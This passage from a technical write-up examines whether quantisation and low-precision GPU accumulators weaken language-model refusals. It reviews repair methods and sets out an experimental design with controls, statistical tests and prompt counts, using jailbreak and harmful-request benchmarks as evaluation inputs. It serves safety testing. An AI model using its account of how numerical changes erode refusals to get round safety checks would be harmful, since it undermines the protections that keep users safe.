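*Q-resafe* proposes a repair as well as the audit described earlier. It takes a model that has already lost refusals and trains it on pairs of replies, with the original model's reply as the better one and the quantised model's as the worse. To limit side effects, it updates only the weights that seem most important to safety. A usual way to score a weight's importance is

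$$\left|\,w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

where $L$ is a loss on safety examples. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero.

This method has the most direct evidence of those for quantised weights. Its developers measured attack success and reported that the repaired models were about as safe as the originals. Wee and colleagues object that it needs curated data and an extra round of training, and that it works only for weight-only quantisation with mixed precision. The repair is also specific to one build, because a different quantiser would produce different rounding errors and the developer would have to repeat the process.

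Critical-weight protection uses a similar score but applies it before rounding does any damage. The quantiser keeps the highest-scoring weights in 16 bits and rounds the rest. Keeping 1 per cent of the weights in 16 bits adds only 0.12 bits per weight to a 4-bit build, plus some space to record their positions. The kernel is more complicated because it must combine two formats in one dot product.

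The usual score may not be the best one for this purpose, because it estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, whereas rounding moves the weight to a nearby value. If rounding changes a weight by $\delta$, the first-order change in the loss is $\delta\,\partial L/\partial w$, so a weight already on the 4-bit grid needs no protection, however important it is. Han could not isolate the effect of weight protection on accuracy, and an effect on accuracy would not by itself show an effect on refusal.

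Keeping a weight at full precision does not make the accumulator more precise. A low-precision accumulator can still lose the weight's product when adding it to the running sum.

### Training for wider margins

Fine-tuning could also widen margins directly, by adding a penalty whenever the top two tokens' scores are too close. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batching test, 4.3 per cent of choices in FP16 had margins below 0.05, and raising those margins above 0.05 would have removed all the flips. In BF16, training would have to widen margins by about ten times as much.

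The penalty has to be relative to the size of the logits. A model could double every margin by doubling all its logits, but floating-point spacing would double too, so every error would be twice as large and the same tokens would flip.

To protect refusal, the training would have to widen the refusal margin, not the gap between the top two tokens, and widen it in the right direction for each prompt. If the model already answers a jailbreak, widening the margin in its current direction would only make the harmful answer more stable. Training in the right direction amounts to ordinary safety tuning with an emphasis on close decisions, and it would carry the same risk of refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

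### Better arithmetic or a more tolerant model

Developers can use more accurate arithmetic without knowing how refusal works. A smaller error helps every decision the model makes, and developers can check it by comparing outputs with those of an FP32 run. More accurate arithmetic also can't train the model to over-refuse. The drawback is slower kernels or, for LAMP, the need for hardware that does not exist yet. AXE is the exception because it changes the model, so it needs the same safety tests as any other quantiser.

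A more tolerant model needs little or no extra compute to run, but almost all the evidence comes from errors in stored weights or activations. Whether the benefit carries over to accumulators probably depends on the method. A refusal margin of 2 stays positive after a shift of 0.5, whether the shift comes from a rounded weight or a truncated sum, so QuadA and margin training could plausibly help with both. *Q-resafe* and the contrastive loss fit the model to the rounding errors of one particular build, so they don't account for the new error if that build later runs on a GPU that adds differently.

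Promotion is the obvious first step for the H100's native FP8 unit, since it adds little computation, leaves the weights unchanged and removes most of the error in the worst case. The methods that alter the model are better suited to 4-bit weights, where the error is larger and no accumulator can undo it.

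## How to test whether an accumulator changes refusal

To isolate the accumulator, a tester needs two versions of a model that multiply the same numbers but add the products differently. Software can imitate the adder, so the tester doesn't need particular chips. It is harder to keep everything else the same and to use enough prompts, because the effect is probably small.

### What to change and what to hold fixed

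A model with FP8 weights and activations is the obvious choice, because the H100 and L40S add FP8 products with only 13 fractional bits. The tester stores the weights once and sets the activation scales in advance from sample text. If the software computed a new scale for every token, as many servers do, an error in one layer would change the scales in the next. Even with fixed scales, the activations will diverge between accumulators after the first layer, and some will round to different FP8 values. The tester should allow these differences because they are an effect of the accumulator.

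The prompts, chat template, batch and decoding method also stay the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* lists what two runs must share to match bit for bit: the GPU model, the stored weights, how the model is split across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. In one comparison, hidden states differed by 1 to 5 per cent between an older and a newer version of Nvidia's libraries, a difference that could easily hide the effect of an accumulator.

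Some software also tunes itself when it starts. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* cites a bug report in which greedy output changed between fresh starts because the compiler timed several ways of computing a sum and kept the fastest. The tester should save the chosen method and reuse it.

The conditions in the next table all use blocks of 32 products, and each narrow one differs from another condition in only one setting.

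| Condition | Fractional bits | Rounding | Promotion to FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 25 | Truncation | None |
| Identical rerun | 25 | Truncation | None |
| Different order of addition | 25 | Truncation | None |
| Narrow | 13 | Truncation | None |
| Narrow, promoted | 13 | Truncation | Every 128 products |
| Narrow, to nearest | 13 | To nearest | None |
| Reference plus matched noise | 25 | Truncation | None |

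The tests should use the file that people will run. Differences between builds can be deliberate, so a pass on the original model does not show that the deployed one would pass.

### A software accumulator

The most controlled version of the test runs in software. Khattak and Mikaitis provide a general model of a matrix unit in which the user sets the internal precision, rounding and block size. Their model does not reproduce the order in which Nvidia's libraries add up long sums. This matters for predicting how a language model would reply on a particular GPU, but not for comparing two accumulators that use the same order.

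Testers can also emulate a whole model. The emulator in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* runs on ordinary processors and reproduced, bit for bit, a complete pass through Qwen3-4B on an A100 for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. Its tests used 16-bit inputs, so a tester would have to add the FP8 unit and the scaling steps to the emulator.

*MIAO* (2026), which studies accumulator designs for a proposed chip, comes close to the experiment needed here. Its simulator replaces selected matrix multiplications in a language model with versions that have a user-chosen accumulator format, and leaves the other operations in BF16. The paper measures perplexity, but running the same simulator on harmful requests would be a fairly small change. However, the simulated adder does not match the one in any current GPU.

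Some low-precision simulators would not work for this test. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro point out that some, such as QPyTorch, round whole arrays of numbers but multiply matrices with an ordinary FP32 accumulator. A tester who used one would measure storage error and might mistake it for accumulation error.

Emulation is slow but probably practical for a small model. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations to process 7,800 prompts of 200 tokens. This would take 13 minutes in ordinary arithmetic at the speed that *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* assumes for a 192-core server processor. The paper suggests multiplying such figures by at least ten to allow for emulation, which gives about two hours per condition. Generating 400-token replies as well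 would raise this to more than six hours. Real times could be much longer, because generating one token at a time uses a processor inefficiently.

A tester could save time by emulating the accumulator only for the prompt and roughly the first ten tokens of the reply, then generating the rest on a GPU with the same kernel in every condition. This fits the evidence that the opening tokens largely decide refusal, but it would miss any effect of the accumulator later in the reply.

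### Settings on a real GPU

PyTorch already has a suitable switch, the `use_fast_accum` option in `torch._scaled_mm`. A reply in the forum thread *What does the `use_fast_accum` option do in `torch._scaled_mm`* quotes Nvidia's documentation for FP8 multiplication, which says that with fast accumulation on, the library no longer periodically promotes intermediate results to higher precision. On an H100, toggling only this option would come close to comparing the narrow accumulator with and without promotion.

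Kuebler (2025) added a similar choice to an FP8 attention kernel for vLLM. The kernel promotes its partial sums at an adjustable interval, and a compile-time flag restores the old behaviour. Promotion slowed token generation by around 5 per cent. For 16-bit models, PyTorch has an option that lets some GPUs round intermediate sums to FP16. In *Use NVRTC to explore MMA instruction variants*, gau-nernst notes that changing the accumulator's format is trivial in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels.

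These options isolate the accumulator's effect less well than a software model does. The PyTorch option only permits the reduced precision, so turning it on may change nothing. Setting a flag could also cause a library to use a different kernel, with a different order of addition. The documentation is not a reliable guide to what the chip does, either. According to Mazumder and colleagues, Nvidia guarantees at least single precision for one FP8 instruction, but Ada chips provide less, and Nvidia gives no guarantee for the B200's newest instructions.

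To find an accumulator's precision, the tester adds 1 and two equal small numbers, then reduces the small numbers until they no longer affect the result. With 13 fractional bits, two copies of $2^{-13}$ change the result, but two copies of $2^{-14}$ do not. To check whether the setting changes anything besides the sum, the tester multiplies small whole numbers chosen so that no product or running total reaches 16,384. Both accumulators add these exactly, so their outputs should match in every bit. If they don't, the setting has also changed a scale or a conversion. Because the sums are exact, this check can't detect a change in the order of addition.

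The software model can change one feature of the arithmetic at a time, which separates the features' effects on refusal. Comparing the H100's two FP8 instructions looks easier, but they also differ in grouping and rounding, either of which could explain a change in refusal.

### Controls

The identical rerun should reproduce every token. If it doesn't, something else is varying, and the tester has to find it before continuing. Kaya's reruns passed this check. On a GPU server, one matching rerun may not be enough because restarts can differ.

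Changing the order of addition at full width shows how many replies change when the arithmetic differs but is no less accurate. Greedy decoding can turn even a tiny numerical difference into different text, so the changes seen with the narrow accumulator have to be compared with this baseline. With FP8 inputs, many 25-bit sums are exact in any order, so reordering may change very little.

The noise control separates the size of the error from its direction. Comparing truncation with rounding to nearest can't do this alone, because rounding to nearest also makes the error much smaller. Instead, at every layer the software computes each dot product with both accumulators from the same inputs. If the wide sum is $w$ and the narrow one is $n$, the error is $n - w$. The software passes on

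$$w + r\,(n - w)$$

where $r$ is +1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss for each output. If 4,096 positive products lose 341 to truncation, the control is wrong by the same 341, but upwards half the time.

If the narrow accumulator lowers refusal by two points and the noise leaves it unchanged, the size of the error alone does not explain the drop. If both lower refusal equally, the model is probably sensitive to any error this large, as the models in Zhang and colleagues' noise experiments seemed to be. The tester should repeat the noise test with several random seeds. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro used five seeds for each stochastic-rounding setting in their main tests.

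Choosing the sign $r$ at random for each output also destroys any pattern in the error across outputs, so a difference between the two conditions could come from that pattern or from the consistent bias toward zero. Setting $r = -1$ everywhere keeps the pattern but reverses its direction, much like Kaya's mirror-image weights. If refusal falls with the real error and rises with the reversed one, the direction of the error affects refusal.

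### Outcomes

The refusal margin at the first token takes the least compute to measure of any outcome, because it needs only one pass through the prompt. The first token can be ambiguous, so the tester can also supply two fixed openings, one refusing and one complying, and compare the probabilities the model gives them, still without generating any text.

A margin doesn't show what the user receives, so the experiment also needs full replies to plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look harmful. Jailbreaks are more likely to reveal a small shift. To test capability, Kadadekar paired the safety prompts with questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. If those answers change as often as refusals do, refusal isn't especially sensitive to the accumulator.

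The tester can use the reference margins to reduce the number of full replies needed. One way is to generate replies for every prompt with a small margin and for a random sample of the rest, then weight the sample so that the results represent the whole set. The choice of prompts must depend only on the reference run, not on which prompts have already flipped.

### McNemar's test

Each prompt gets a label under both accumulators, so the data are pairs. McNemar's test ignores the prompts whose label stayed the same and looks at how the changed ones split. If the accumulator has no net effect, each change is equally likely to go toward complying or toward refusing, like a coin toss. With $n_c$ changes toward complying and $n_r$ toward refusing, the test statistic is approximately

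$$z = \frac{n_c - n_r}{\sqrt{n_c + n_r}}$$

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level. With few changes, the exact coin-toss probabilities are better.

Kaya used the exact test throughout. On prefilled requests, Qwen2.5-3B's changed labels split 68 to 33. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 6 times in 10,000. A split of 51 to 50 would have involved the same number of changed labels but given no evidence of a shift.

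The test treats prompts as independent, but ten rewordings of one request tend to change together, so they carry less information than ten different requests. To allow for this, Kaya grouped the SORRY-Bench prompts by their 120 underlying questions.

### How many prompts

Let $d$ be the share of labels that change and $s$ the net shift in the rate. (Earlier formulas used $s$ for the size of the noise.) Score each prompt +1 if it changes toward complying, −1 if it changes toward refusing and 0 otherwise. The scores have mean $s$ and variance $d - s^2$, so over $N$ prompts the standard error of the shift is $\sqrt{(d-s^2)/N}$. To have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the true shift must be about 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85, and

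$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,(d - s^2)}{s^2}$$

| Labels changed, $d$ | Net shift, $s$ | Prompts needed | Expected split of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 7,800 | 431 to 353 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 3,100 | 23 to 8 |
| 3% | 0.15 points | 105,000 | 1,650 to 1,490 |

The second case needs fewer prompts than the first, even though its shift is half as large, because far fewer changes cancel each other out. With only about 31 changes, the exact test has slightly less than 80 per cent power, so a careful tester would add some prompts.

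The last row uses the rough guess of 0.15 points for a 13-bit accumulator and the lowest share of changed labels among Kaya's 8-bit builds. No ordinary refusal benchmark has as many prompts as that row requires. Even 7,800 prompts is about fourteen times the 562 plainly harmful requests in Kaya's study.

Margins can detect a smaller effect because every prompt contributes to the estimate, not just the few that flip. If the accumulator changes the margins by $b$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the test needs

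$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

For the jailbreak margins assumed earlier, the density of prompts near zero is about 0.4 per unit of margin, so a bias of 0.004 shifts the refusal rate by 0.16 percentage points. With $\sigma = 0.2$, detecting this bias takes about 20,000 prompts when comparing margins and 200,000 when comparing refusal labels. With $\sigma = 0.02$, it takes about 200 and 20,000. A pilot run would show which value of $\sigma$ is realistic.

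This comparison assumes that the bias is the same for prompts near the refusal boundary as for the rest. It might not be, and only prompts near the boundary are likely to flip. A change in the average margin would be good evidence that the accumulator shifts the model in one direction, but the tester would still need full replies to know how many prompts the model no longer refuses.

To show that a non-significant effect is negligible, Kaya required the 90 per cent confidence interval to lie within 5 percentage points of zero, but that range is too wide for an accumulator. A range of 1 point would need about 8,600 prompts for 80 per cent power, assuming that 10 per cent of labels change and there is no true shift. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* calculates that even zero flips in 2,400 decisions are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15 per cent.

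### Judge error and unfinished replies

All these figures assume correct labels. Suppose instead that a judge mislabels 5 per cent of replies at random and the accumulator changes the wording of every reply. In the case with $d$ = 1 per cent and $s$ = 0.5 points, about 10 per cent of the judge's labels would differ between conditions, and the measured net shift would be 0.45 points. The experiment would then need about 40,000 prompts instead of 3,100. If only a tenth of the replies changed wording, it would need about 6,800, provided the judge gives identical text the same label and so makes the same mistakes on unchanged replies in both conditions. The tester should therefore judge each distinct reply to a prompt once and reuse the label.

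The better remedy is to have people read every pair that the judge labelled differently, without knowing which accumulator produced which reply. When a person read the apparent flips in Kadadekar's batching study, most turned out not to be flips. The judge can also miss changes, so people should read a random sample of the other pairs too, larger than Kaya's. Pairs whose replies differ in wording are the most useful to sample, since identical replies can't differ in whether they refuse.

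Replies cut off by a length limit are harder to label. In Kaya's tests, 85 per cent of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B build's replies to prefilled requests reached the 128-token limit. The judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9 per cent of cut-off replies and 12.9 per cent of finished ones. When Kaya raised the limit to 384 tokens for 150 prompts, Qwen's shift grew from 4.0 to 6.0 points, while Llama-3.2-3B's shift on its jailbreaks stayed at −10.7 points.

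It is better to set a length limit that nearly all replies fit within, and to report how many reach it under each accumulator, than to drop the unfinished replies. Only 33 of Kaya's 562 Qwen pairs had two finished replies, and if an accumulator makes the model wordier, dropping the rest would remove different prompts from each condition. Incoherent replies need their own label so that they don't count as refusals or compliance.
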